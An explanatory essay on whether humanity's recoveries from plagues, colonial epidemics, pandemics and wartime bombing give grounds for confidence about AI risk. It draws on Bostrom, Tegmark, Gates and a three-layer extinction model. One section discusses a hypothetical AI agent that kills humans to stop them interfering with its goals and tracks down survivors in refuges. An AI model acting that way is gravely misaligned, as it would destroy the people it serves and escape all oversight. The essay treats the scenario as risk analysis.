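# What past catastrophes show about recovery, prevention and AI risk

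## The argument from survival and the objection to it

People who are hopeful about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that humanity has lived through plagues, world wars, nuclear crises and a hole in the ozone layer, and each time recovered or learned to manage the danger, so it will probably manage AI as well. Critics answer that most of this record consists of people rebuilding after harm, and that a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to rebuild or learn from it. Eight cases, from the Black Death in the fourteenth century to the AI failures of 2026, give mixed evidence on who is right.

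In this dispute, prevention means stopping a disaster before it does any harm. Response means limiting a disaster that has begun, before it reaches the whole world. Recovery means regaining population, institutions or abilities afterwards. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, though some writers use the word only for humanity's capacity to survive a global catastrophe. An extinction-level danger is one that could kill everyone. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives two examples besides extinction: a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out.

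Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the optimistic argument in July 2023. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he wrote that the best reason to believe people can manage the risks is that "we have done it before". Kelly reported for CNN, in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle*, that Gates compared AI with the arrival of the automobile, after which the public had to adopt seat belts.

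In the opening of his post, which OODA Loop reprinted, Gates asked whether a future AI might decide it doesn't need humans and want to get rid of them. He called that a fair question and gave it the same answer as the others. But the risks he went on to discuss were those that "are already present, or soon will be", as WRAL TechWire (2023) noted: deepfakes, attacks on people and governments, job losses, biased systems, and trouble in schools. A first failure in any of these would leave plenty of people alive, so the comparison with cars is reasonable for them. It is much weaker for an AI that wants to get rid of people, a question Gates raised and then set aside.

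Three years later, Gates's tone had changed. In an essay of nearly 6,000 words published in August 2026, he wrote of the arrival of AI that "right now we are not preparing for it" and that there is no plan (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, *Fortune*). In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, he rejects his own earlier analogy, calling comparisons with past innovations "misleading" because the move from farm to office work took generations and created jobs that required human thinking, whereas AI can do the thinking itself. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said the chance of "a net negative outcome" on the current course was very high.

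This mostly does not put Gates on the critics' side. The three risks he stressed in 2026 were job losses, criminals with new powers (bioterrorists among them), and children who grow up with AI companions in place of friends. He objects to relying on the historical record because of speed. New institutions take years to build, and he thinks governments that wait for mass unemployment before starting will start too late. Although he no longer treats history as grounds for confidence, he still looks to it for institutions to copy. *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026) proposes a global body for AI that would borrow from nuclear inspections, international aviation rules and the agreements to protect the ozone layer.

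### Learning that requires survivors

The critics' objection predates the current AI boom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal for the people it destroys, and the thinning of the ozone layer was global but endurable. Bostrom reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, and argued that nothing in human experience has prepared people to handle them. Human instincts and institutions developed through long experience with predators, poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and wars, all of which happened many times and left survivors who adjusted.

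That process is trial and error, in which people make something safer by using it, failing, and correcting what failed. Bostrom described the reactive approach as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from the experience. If a danger is global and terminal, people can't limit the damage or learn from it afterwards. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote, so people would have to act on foresight and accept the costs of prevention before anything has gone wrong.

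In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) argued that humanity's survival is strong evidence that natural dangers are small, but weak evidence about man-made ones. Some simple arithmetic, which is not his, shows why. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the species in any given century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The real risk from asteroids, volcanoes and the like is therefore almost certainly far below 1 per cent a century. By contrast, if a man-made danger had existed for eighty years and carried a 10 per cent risk per century, people would have had about a 92 per cent chance of surviving it so far. Their survival is therefore hardly evidence that the danger is small, and for a technology that does not yet exist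 there is no record at all.

Even the long record of surviving natural hazards is slightly weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as Bostrom acknowledged in a note. It is subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes cannot appear in the record. No species can look back on its own extinction, so every observer who checks will find that their species has always survived, whatever the odds were.

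The physicist Max Tegmark reached the same conclusion in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), which describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. For most of history, wisdom could lag behind. People invented fire, burned things down, and then came up with fire alarms and extinguishers; they invented the car, crashed it, and then came up with driving schools, seat belts and airbags. Tegmark thought this acceptable as long as wisdom caught up in time. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, he thought it might not, and he wanted people to work out the precautions beforehand because a failed first attempt could also be the last. A year later, in the NHPR radio commentary *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, he called learning from mistakes "an awful strategy" for such technologies. He instead proposed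 following the Apollo programme, whose leaders worked through everything that could go wrong before they put astronauts on a rocket.

Gates and Tegmark both use the seat belt as an example, on opposite sides of the argument. They agree about how cars became safer but disagree about whether the worst failures of AI would resemble a car crash, which kills some people and leaves drivers, engineers and legislators alive to learn from it.

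The objection has limits, and Bostrom himself pointed out a serious one. Getting precautions right in advance requires winning support for action against a harm that is still hypothetical, which few institutions can do reliably. Clumsy attempts may add to the danger, because governments can use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or cuts to civil liberties. The case against trial and error therefore does not show that foresight works any better. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further and defended trial and error as the way societies become safe at all. AI researchers also dispute whether advanced AI allows only one attempt.

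People can also learn about an unsurvivable disaster by heeding a warning shot, a survivable failure that reveals a larger danger of the same kind. Bostrom thought a major catastrophe short of extinction might one day lead the world to take the larger risks seriously, though he called this the worst possible way to concentrate minds. Much therefore depends on whether a danger first appears in a smaller form.

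### Fuller's reply

The sociologist Steve Fuller is one of the few optimists who state outright the premise that the objection attacks. In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that Bostrom and others both overestimate and underestimate human intelligence. He wrote that people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity, and that "we're not so weak as to be unable to recover" from errors made in the ordinary course of science and technology. He compared worry about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the size of the possible loss, eternal damnation, overshadows the question of how likely it is.

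Fuller would rather revive the thinking of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn asked how to rebuild after a thermonuclear war that had killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the world's population, and he wanted the technologies needed for rebuilding to be ready beforehand. Fuller argues that preparing to rebuild is politically easier than preventing the war through, for example, unilateral disarmament, and that the inventions would be useful even if the war never happened. He also draws on the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who held that countries that industrialise late do it faster because they can learn from those ahead of them. Fuller thinks survivors of a catastrophe would have the same advantage over the civilisation that had failed.

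Bostrom also expected people to eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse, and said that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would fail. But Kahn's scenario begins with at least half of humanity alive. It doesn't apply if nobody survives, so Fuller's whole case depends on his claim that people cannot build anything capable of killing everyone. In an earlier piece for the IEET, he made the milder claim that a disaster killing a large part of humanity is much more likely than one killing all of it. That may well be true, but it still leaves some probability of extinction. His Cold War example is also awkward for his case because doomsday never happened, as he says, so nobody ever tested Kahn's plans for recovering from it.

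The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. In a world of eight billion, the 99 per cent war would leave 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, and human history would continue.

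### Three layers of defence

Part of the problem is that "surviving a danger" covers several different achievements. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg distinguished them in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper from the University of Oxford. They asked why so many harmful processes never come close to causing human extinction, and suggested that a process must break through three layers of defence to do so.

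Prevention is the outermost layer of defence, and some of it happens without planning because people tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them. A danger gets past this layer if it depends little on human activity, like an asteroid, or if its harm appears late, like that of asbestos. The next layer is response, in which people who recognise a great harm may cooperate to contain it, unless it moves too fast, stays hidden too long or wrecks their ability to cooperate. The last layer is resilience, which comes from people living scattered across the planet, some out of contact for months and some with years of stored food. A catastrophe must reach all of them, or stop the survivors from ever recovering, to end the species.

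In this framework, "resilience" refers narrowly to humanity as a whole after a global catastrophe. The United Nations' disaster office applies the word to any community that absorbs a shock and recovers. A city that rebuilt after an earthquake was resilient in the UN's sense, but its rebuilding did not test the framework's third layer.

The probability *p* that a danger causes extinction within some period is then a product of three factors:

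p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that a catastrophe, once begun, becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Because *g* and *e* are each conditional on the earlier layer failing, multiplying the three gives the overall probability of extinction.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the later layers matter. In it, two dangers are equally likely to strike, but only one is easy to contain.

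| | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containable danger | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Runaway danger | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

The containable danger has one chance in 2,000 of ending the species, and the runaway danger has about two in five. The gap is just as wide once a catastrophe has begun, when the chance that it goes on to extinction is g × e. For the containable danger that chance is 0.001, so 999 catastrophes in 1,000 leave survivors who can study what went wrong. For the runaway danger it is 0.81, so only 19 in 100 do. A society that had met only containable dangers would have a long, accurate history of recovering from disasters, but could not tell from it whether the next danger was a runaway one.

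Halving any one factor halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor can be halved the most times with the resources available. A factor close to 1 is usually a poor target. If a large asteroid hits, the effects will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does, so effort is better spent on deflecting it beforehand or on securing food supplies. For most dangers, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers, because the easiest improvements in any one layer run out. Bostrom's and Tegmark's objection concerns the case where *g* and *e* are both high and hard to reduce, so that lowering *p* depends almost entirely on prevention.

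AI might be such a case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include one AI scenario among their examples, and call it speculative: rapid, unforeseen learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class it as an "agency risk" because an agent trying to kill everyone could seek out the survivors. It could work out in advance where people would hide and what they would need, and change its methods when a refuge held out. A burst of gamma rays could also kill everyone, but by striking the whole planet at once. A pandemic has to travel with its hosts, so it may miss submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a sealed shelter. Being scattered would therefore protect humanity less against an intelligent opponent, human or machine, than against a plague, and *e* would be correspondingly higher.

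The argument covers why recovery would be hard if a capable AI set out to kill people, but not how likely that is. Its classification of the scenario is also out of date. In 2020 the authors classified it as an "unseen" risk, meaning that the people who trigger the disaster do not know it could happen. By August 2026 Gates had told Axios that he knew of nobody in the industry who was not concerned. Under the authors' scheme, a harm that its makers foresee but do not intend is an "accident", which people can at least prepare for.

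### What to ask of a past disaster

Anyone who cites a past disaster as a reason for hope or fear about AI should be able to answer three questions about it. The first is whether the harm came before people acted. If they acted only after the deaths had begun, prevention had already failed, and the case is evidence about response and recovery.

Recovery from past catastrophes was usually possible because the disaster had left something untouched, such as unharmed regions, surviving institutions, stored knowledge or outside help. The argument from survival applies to AI only to the extent that something similar would remain after an AI catastrophe.

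People can rebuild everything they lost in a disaster and still fail to prevent a repeat, because they learned nothing or learned the wrong thing.

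## Epidemics from the Black Death to Covid-19

Europe regained the population it lost in the Black Death long before it learned to keep plague out. The disease reached Sicily in October 1347 on ships from the Crimea and crossed the continent in about five years. By 1600 Europe had as many people as before the epidemic, but plague was still killing people in its ports in the eighteenth century.

### How many people died

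No government counted the Black Death's victims, so historians work from tax lists, parish registers and court papers. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that about 40 per cent of Europe's population died, based on figures for 274 places. In an essay on measuring the Black Death, the global health researcher Saloni Dattani compares this with higher estimates by the historians John Aberth (51 to 58 per cent) and Ole Benedictow (more than 60 per cent), and explains why such figures are so uncertain. In England, for example, church records show how many parish priests needed replacing, which suggests a death rate between 40 and 73 per cent. But priests were older than most people and visited the sick, and some may have fled or resigned rather than died.

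Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, used pollen instead of written records, counting it in 1,634 sediment samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Medieval farming needed many workers, so where half of them had died, scrub and then forest should have replaced grain. The researchers compared the century before the plague with the century after it and found this change in some regions, such as central Italy, but grain growing held steady or expanded in others, including Poland. Izdebski told The New York Times (2022) that nobody could any longer say the plague had killed half of Europe.

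Aberth doubts this because trade, travel and migration connected medieval Europe so closely, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Black Death Wasn’t as Deadly as Previously Thought, Research Suggests*. Pollen is also an imperfect measure of deaths, because it shows where people farmed, and survivors moved. In 28 English counties, Jedwab and colleagues found more deserted villages where *fewer* people had died, because peasants left for emptier places with better prospects. The dispute matters less for recovery, since at least a third of Europeans survived by all these estimates.

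### Why the cities filled up again

Jedwab and colleagues followed 165 cities that held 60 per cent of western Europe's urban population in 1300. Death rates varied widely. Venice lost about 60 per cent of its people and Milan about 15 per cent. These differences had little to do with a city's size or trade, so the researchers could treat the plague almost as an experiment and test whether the worst-hit cities stayed smaller. If nobody had moved in and births had made up none of the loss, each additional 10 percentage points of mortality would have left a city 10 points smaller. The actual difference was 8.7 points by 1400 and 2.8 by 1500, and it had disappeared by 1600.

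Some cities recovered much faster than that.

| City | Share of people killed | Years to regain its population |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 36% | 5 |
| Lübeck | 30% | 10 |
| Venice | 60% | 25 |
| Florence | 60% | 30 |

Migration explains these figures. Without it, births would have had to exceed deaths by more than 30 per 1,000 inhabitants every year, a rate unheard of before the twentieth century, and in most pre-industrial cities deaths exceeded births. In York, the number of people admitted as freemen of the city rose by 365 per cent in the year of the plague.

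Migrants had good reason to come. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a review of the research, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) call the plague an unusually "pure" demographic shock, because it killed people but left buildings, tools, livestock and farmland untouched. A migrant could move into an empty house near a working harbour, in a city short of labour. Wages eventually rose, but in England prices rose too, and real wages did not return to their pre-plague level until the 1380s. Knowledge also mostly survived. Many skilled people died, but the plague killed rich and poor, young and old at similar rates, so probably no widespread trade lost everyone who could practise it.

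Migrants preferred some cities to others, and those on the coast or in the Hanseatic League, a northern European trading network, recovered faster. Being at a crossroads of old Roman or medieval routes also helped, and rivers became important from the seventeenth century. Cities with none of these advantages tended to stay small, and some collapsed for good. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that even Venice, Florence and Cologne might have ended up near the bottom of the 165 cities without such advantages. Recovery was also slower where serfdom tied peasants to the land. The average therefore hides many local failures, and some of the people the better sites gained came from villages that never filled up again.

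Human precautions did little to end the Black Death. Doctors had no effective treatment, and no city yet practised quarantine. The first wave died out after a little more than three years, and Jedwab and colleagues attribute this to growing immunity and milder strains of the bacterium. Cities that the plague reached three years after it arrived in Sicily had death rates 39 percentage points lower, on average, than those it reached in the first month. Dattani notes that small, isolated communities in Greenland, Iceland and Finland seem to have escaped it entirely. Europeans survived largely because of how the disease behaved and how scattered they were, and these factors would not necessarily protect people against an engineered organism such as mirror bacteria.

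### Quarantine and three more centuries of plague

People slowly learned from the Black Death. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik in Croatia, may have lost as many as two thirds of its inhabitants in 1348, according to Lukežić and Polašek (2021), in *Fairer and healthier world for everyone*. The city lived on trade between East and West, and plague usually came from the same eastern countries as the goods. Closing the port in every epidemic would have ruined the city, as *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) explains. On 27 July 1377 its Great Council compromised by requiring anyone arriving from a plague area to spend 30 days in isolation, on islands off the city, before entering. The edict, which *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era* summarises, also required 30 days of isolation for townspeople who visited the new arrivals or took them food without permission.

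Other cities adopted the idea. Marseille introduced a 40-day detention in 1383, according to *Osler and the Infected Letter*, which gave quarantine its name, from the Italian for forty. Ragusa had a health office by 1390, and Venice opened a permanent plague hospital on an island in 1423. During the Italian epidemic of 1575 to 1578, health boards tracked the disease as it spread.

All this happened without any understanding of plague. *Plague, Religion and Urban Space in Sixteenth-Century Antwerp* describes how city governments blamed miasma, poisonous vapours from rotting matter, and imposed strict hygiene rules to reduce it. Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium only in 1894, in Hong Kong. A waiting period can still work without a correct theory, because it gives symptoms time to appear. This is a strong example of trial and error, but it also shows how many mistakes the method may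 require. People who didn't know that fleas carried plague from rats could isolate every traveller and still let in an infected rat.

Outbreaks continued in various cities for about 350 years, according to *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*. Venice had as much experience of plague control as any state in Europe, yet the Ionian Islands, which it ruled, had 11 epidemics in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *Venetian Rule and Control of Plague Epidemics on the Ionian Islands* reports that only two arrived by the Mediterranean trade routes, while the others came from nearby mainland Greece and Ottoman ports, with which the islanders traded constantly. The authorities cut off contact during outbreaks but could not do so permanently.

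Marseille's failure in 1720 is harder to excuse, because the city had been quarantining travellers for more than three centuries. That May the *Grand-Saint-Antoine*, a merchant ship from the eastern Mediterranean, arrived after several people had died on board. Its cargo included valuable cloth that merchants wanted to sell at a summer fair. Under commercial pressure, officials relaxed their rules and let goods into the city's quarantine station instead of holding the ship and everything on it at a remote island. Plague spread from the station and killed about 40,000 of the city's roughly 90,000 inhabitants.

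By then Europe had long since regained its pre-plague population. Recovery had not depended on knowing how to prevent the next epidemic, and the cities that got better at prevention had dozens of outbreaks to learn from.

### The Americas after 1492

Many societies in the Americas never recovered. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 regional estimates of the population when Columbus arrived. Its best estimate is 60.5 million, and the middle half of the results runs from 45 to 78 million. By 1600 about 6 million people were left, a loss of 90 per cent.

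The starting figure is uncertain. Other scholars have proposed totals from about 40 million to 112 million, and Koch and colleagues included every published estimate without judging its quality. Even if only 45 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, a fall to 6 million would still be a loss of 87 per cent.

The epidemics in the Americas were so much worse than the Black Death partly because several new diseases arrived one after another. Smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and others reached people who had no immunity to any of them, so someone who survived influenza could still catch smallpox, and later measles. A single new disease often killed about 30 per cent of a population. At that rate, 70 people out of 100 survive one epidemic, 49 survive two, 24 survive four and fewer than six survive eight. Europe had further outbreaks of plague after 1352, but they were usually local and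 killed far fewer people than the first.

Koch and colleagues consider epidemics the main cause of death among Indigenous Americans, but also describe how conquest made them deadlier. Europeans waged war on Indigenous peoples, enslaved them and forced them to move. Birth rates fell, the sick had nobody to nurse them, and crops failed because too few healthy people remained to tend them. A rival explanation is that low genetic diversity left Indigenous Americans especially vulnerable, but there is no evidence of a causal link.

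In the Americas, as in Europe, the land survived. About 56 million hectares of farmland, roughly the area of France, went out of use and began to return to forest or other wild vegetation. The people who moved into Europe's emptied cities mostly came from the surrounding society, with the same religion and similar laws, but in the Americas newcomers took much of the best land, which left survivors with less to rebuild on. In 1620, English colonists built Plymouth on the site of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village that an epidemic had emptied a few years earlier, and used fields its people had cleared.

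Many Indigenous peoples survived, and their descendants live throughout the Americas today. But according to one estimate that Koch and colleagues cite, North America's Indigenous population did not reach its lowest point until the 1930s, more than four centuries after first contact. In the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, a people who had once occupied thousands of towns numbered about 500 by the 1950s.

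Humanity survived these epidemics, but many societies did not. In the Americas, an adversary took advantage of the catastrophe. This makes the epidemics there a closer comparison than the Black Death for the kind of AI disaster that worries Bostrom and Tegmark, although even there millions of people survived.

### From 1918 to Covid-19

Modern societies understand infectious disease far better than medieval ones did, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 is a test of whether they also retain what they learn. It killed between 50 and 100 million people, by the estimates Dattani gives, and left a good deal of practical knowledge. American cities that closed schools and banned gatherings early tended to have lower peaks in deaths. In 1919 the sanitary engineer George Soper warned that people could spread the disease before they knew they were ill, and that someone who thought he had a slight cold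 would not isolate himself to protect others.

Both problems returned in 2020, when many governments were short of tests, masks and workable plans. The United States had handed out most of its N95 mask reserve during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced it. By Dattani's figures, Covid-19 killed between 19 and 35 million people.

In an interview early in the pandemic for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, Toby Ord said that humanity mostly learns by trial and error, but that this works only "when we can still feel the sting of the last error", within a couple of election cycles or sometimes generations. After that, he said, governments find it hard to keep paying for defences, even against a danger that experts have predicted. Ord did not consider Covid-19 a threat to humanity's existence, so his point differs from Bostrom's objection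 that learning by trial and error requires survivors. Ord's remark implies that the survivors must also remember the error.

South Korea's experience fits this account. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. When Covid-19 arrived, the officials responsible for testing still remembered the country's serious mistake in 2015, and the government approved a test in February 2020, within weeks of the first case.

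But forgetting does not explain every failure to prepare. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for preparedness, but both lost far more people per head to Covid-19 than South Korea, which ranked ninth. Britain's planners remembered earlier pandemics but drew too narrow a lesson from them. Their plan assumed influenza, and the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

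Decades of earlier research allowed Western countries to begin vaccinating against Covid-19 in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Scientific knowledge survives in journals and laboratories even when the public loses interest, but stockpiles and trained staff need money every year, and a government can cut them without anyone noticing until the next emergency.

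### Smallpox, the strongest counterexample

Smallpox eradication is the best evidence that people can permanently prevent a long-standing cause of suffering. Smallpox was among the deadliest diseases in the Americas after 1492. An epidemic in 1520 killed 30 to 50 per cent of Mexico's Indigenous population, according to Koch and colleagues. In the twentieth century, the disease killed about 300 million people worldwide. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated.

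Several features of smallpox made eradication possible. The virus infected only humans, so once it stopped spreading among people it could not return from an animal host, whereas plague still lives in wild rodents. Nearly every patient developed a recognisable rash, so health workers could find cases without a laboratory. Survivors were immune, and one dose of vaccine gave years of protection. By the 1960s manufacturers could freeze-dry the vaccine so that it withstood tropical heat, and workers with little training could give it with a cheap forked needle.

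Eradicating smallpox also depended on organisation. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign in 1958, and the United States later became one of its main supporters, despite the Cold War. The first effort lacked money and made slow progress. In 1967 WHO began again with a larger budget, and its teams gradually shifted from relying on mass vaccination to finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, which broke the chain of infection with far fewer doses.

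The eradication of smallpox answers Ord's worry about memory better than any other case here. Most countries stopped routine vaccination decades ago because the virus no longer circulates, and the disease has not come back. Governments still have to guard the remaining laboratory stocks. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, caught the disease and died.

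Smallpox eradication was prevention in the full sense, but it is an awkward argument for optimism about AI because it came through a very long series of survivable failures. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and eradication took another 184 years. During that time people tried different vaccines, needles and strategies, and even the global campaign had to be restarted.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

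After Covid-19, governments tried to write its lessons into international law. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as a legally binding instrument to make the world safer and fairer in future pandemics. It is not yet in force because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits.

According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the annex is meant to get countries to quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. A country that expects to be among the last to get vaccines has less reason to hand over samples, and companies can't start work on a vaccine without the samples or their sequences.

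Negotiators missed their original deadline for the annex, the Assembly of May 2026, and a round of talks in September ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates still disagreed about which laboratories and databases should take part, what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, and even how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's original architects warned about the effect of further delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

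In November, after two weeks of talks in Geneva, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Member states now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after Covid-19 began to spread and close to the end of the couple of election cycles Ord describes. If the Assembly adopts the annex, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

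## The two world wars: rebuilt cities and mistaken lessons

The Black Death killed people and left their houses standing, whereas the bombing of Japan in the Second World War mostly destroyed buildings. American bombers targeted 66 cities, where they destroyed almost half of all buildings and made 40 per cent of the people homeless, but in most of these cities they killed no more than a few per cent of the population. The cities recovered remarkably fast. The war as a whole killed between 60 and 80 million people, about 3 per cent of humanity. Countries were much worse at learning from war than at rebuilding after it, since the second war began only 21 years after the first had ended.

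### How Japan's bombed cities grew back

The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein wanted to know whether a violent enough shock could permanently change which cities are large. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed 303 Japanese cities, each with more than 30,000 people in 1925, until 1965. Japan's population was growing, so they measured each city's share of the national total instead of its headcount. They then compared how much that share changed between 1940 and 1947 with how much it changed afterwards:

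later growth = β × wartime growth

A β of 0 means that a city that shrank in the war stayed small, while −1 means that it regained everything it had lost. A city's share might have fallen for reasons unrelated to bombs, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

By 1960 β was −1.05, which means the typical city had fully recovered. Part of this recovery might have been a return to fast growth that had begun before the war. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for each city's pre-war growth, β was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, which means the bombed cities had made up about three quarters of their lost growth within 15 years of the war and all of it within 20.

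Government rebuilding money made little difference to which Japanese cities recovered. It accounted for less than one percentage point of population growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent. Rural prefectures received more money per destroyed building than urban ones.

The method cannot detect losses spread evenly across a country, which matters a great deal for the argument from survival. If a war halved the population of every town and village in Japan, no city's share would change, and β would not reflect the loss. Davis and Weinstein could measure recovery only because the damage was uneven. About 80 per cent of the cities had fewer than 100 casualties, and the country's railways and roads largely survived. In the 144 cities where anyone died, the average death rate was only 1 per cent. Most of the missing residents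 were refugees who could go home once there were houses and jobs.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Returning refugees cannot explain the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Davis and Weinstein, the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima destroyed more than two thirds of the built-up area and killed 20.8 per cent of the residents. The Nagasaki bomb was nearly twice as powerful, but it missed its target by a wide margin in hilly country. It destroyed less than 40 per cent of the built-up area and killed 8.5 per cent of the residents.

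These death rates are probably too low. Hiroshima's city government estimates that 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945, which would be 40 per cent of the roughly 350,000 living there before the attack. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. Newcomers must have replaced many of the dead, even though people feared radiation and discriminated against survivors of the bombs.

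*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) examines Hiroshima block by block. The bomb flattened almost everything within two kilometres of the centre but did much less damage on the outskirts, where some districts gained people as survivors moved in. Within five years the centre was again the busiest part of the city. Natural advantages such as altitude and access to water did not explain its recovery.

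Takeda and Yamagishi favour the explanation that people wanted to live and work near other people. A shopkeeper would reopen in the ruined centre only if she expected customers and neighbours to come back too. Their model of the city also had a second possible outcome, in which nobody expected a recovery and the centre stayed empty. They suggest that official rebuilding plans, the tram network, property rights and popular talk of rebuilding may have led people to expect a recovery. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from a model fitted to where people lived and worked between 1955 and 1975. If they are right, Hiroshima's recovery depended on survivors having good reason to think others would join them.

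### Poorer countries: Vietnam and Laos

Japan was an industrial country before the war. Vietnam in the 1960s was poor and mostly rural, so bombing seemed more likely to trap its people in poverty. The United States dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that it had dropped in all of the Second World War.

*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) used American military records to compare 584 districts. About 70 per cent of the bombs fell on a tenth of the districts, many of them near the 17th parallel, the border between North and South. Foreign powers set that border in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with local economic prospects, so Miguel and Roland could use a district's distance from it to separate the effects of bombing from those of earlier poverty.

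They found no clear lasting harmful effect on poverty rates, literacy or population density. The typical district's poverty rate in 1999 was 41 per cent, and they estimated that an average amount of bombing changed a district's rate by between −1.9 and +3.5 percentage points. The heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s and then to have caught up.

Like the Japanese study, this one compared places within a single country, so it could not measure the war's effect on the country as a whole. In 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, and Miguel and Roland speculate that the war may partly explain the gap. They also warn that countries that recover are the most likely to collect good statistics. Researchers have little data on places where the state collapsed, such as Somalia. This is a milder version of the selection effect that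 Bostrom described.

Studies published since then are less encouraging. Le Thy Ha (2026), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts*, used data on villages in the South instead of whole districts, because a district average can easily hide villages that did not recover. American forces had given villages security scores, and because of rounding, almost identical villages could receive very different amounts of bombing. In 2018 incomes in the bombed villages were more than 50 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, even among people born after the war, although population and schooling had recovered.

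*Collateral Damage* (Riano and Valencia Caicedo, 2024) found that heavily bombed regions of Laos were still poorer almost fifty years later. Bombed places in these countries have usually regained their populations, but their inhabitants have not always become as well off as their neighbours.

### What the rebuilding relied on

Economists had noticed quick recoveries long before there were bombers. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill explained that people constantly use up and replace most of their wealth even in peacetime, so an invading army that burns it only forces them to replace it sooner. But he added that enough of the population must survive the attack and not starve afterwards. If the survivors still have their skills and their land, they have most of what they need to recover.

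Research on German science supports the emphasis on people. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of Allied bombs on research facilities with those of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists. A 10 per cent loss of facilities reduced scientific output slightly, and the effect faded. A 10 per cent loss of scientific talent initially reduced output four times as much, and the effect persisted. Many of the dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, continued their careers in Britain and the United States, so the loss to world science was smaller than the loss to Germany.

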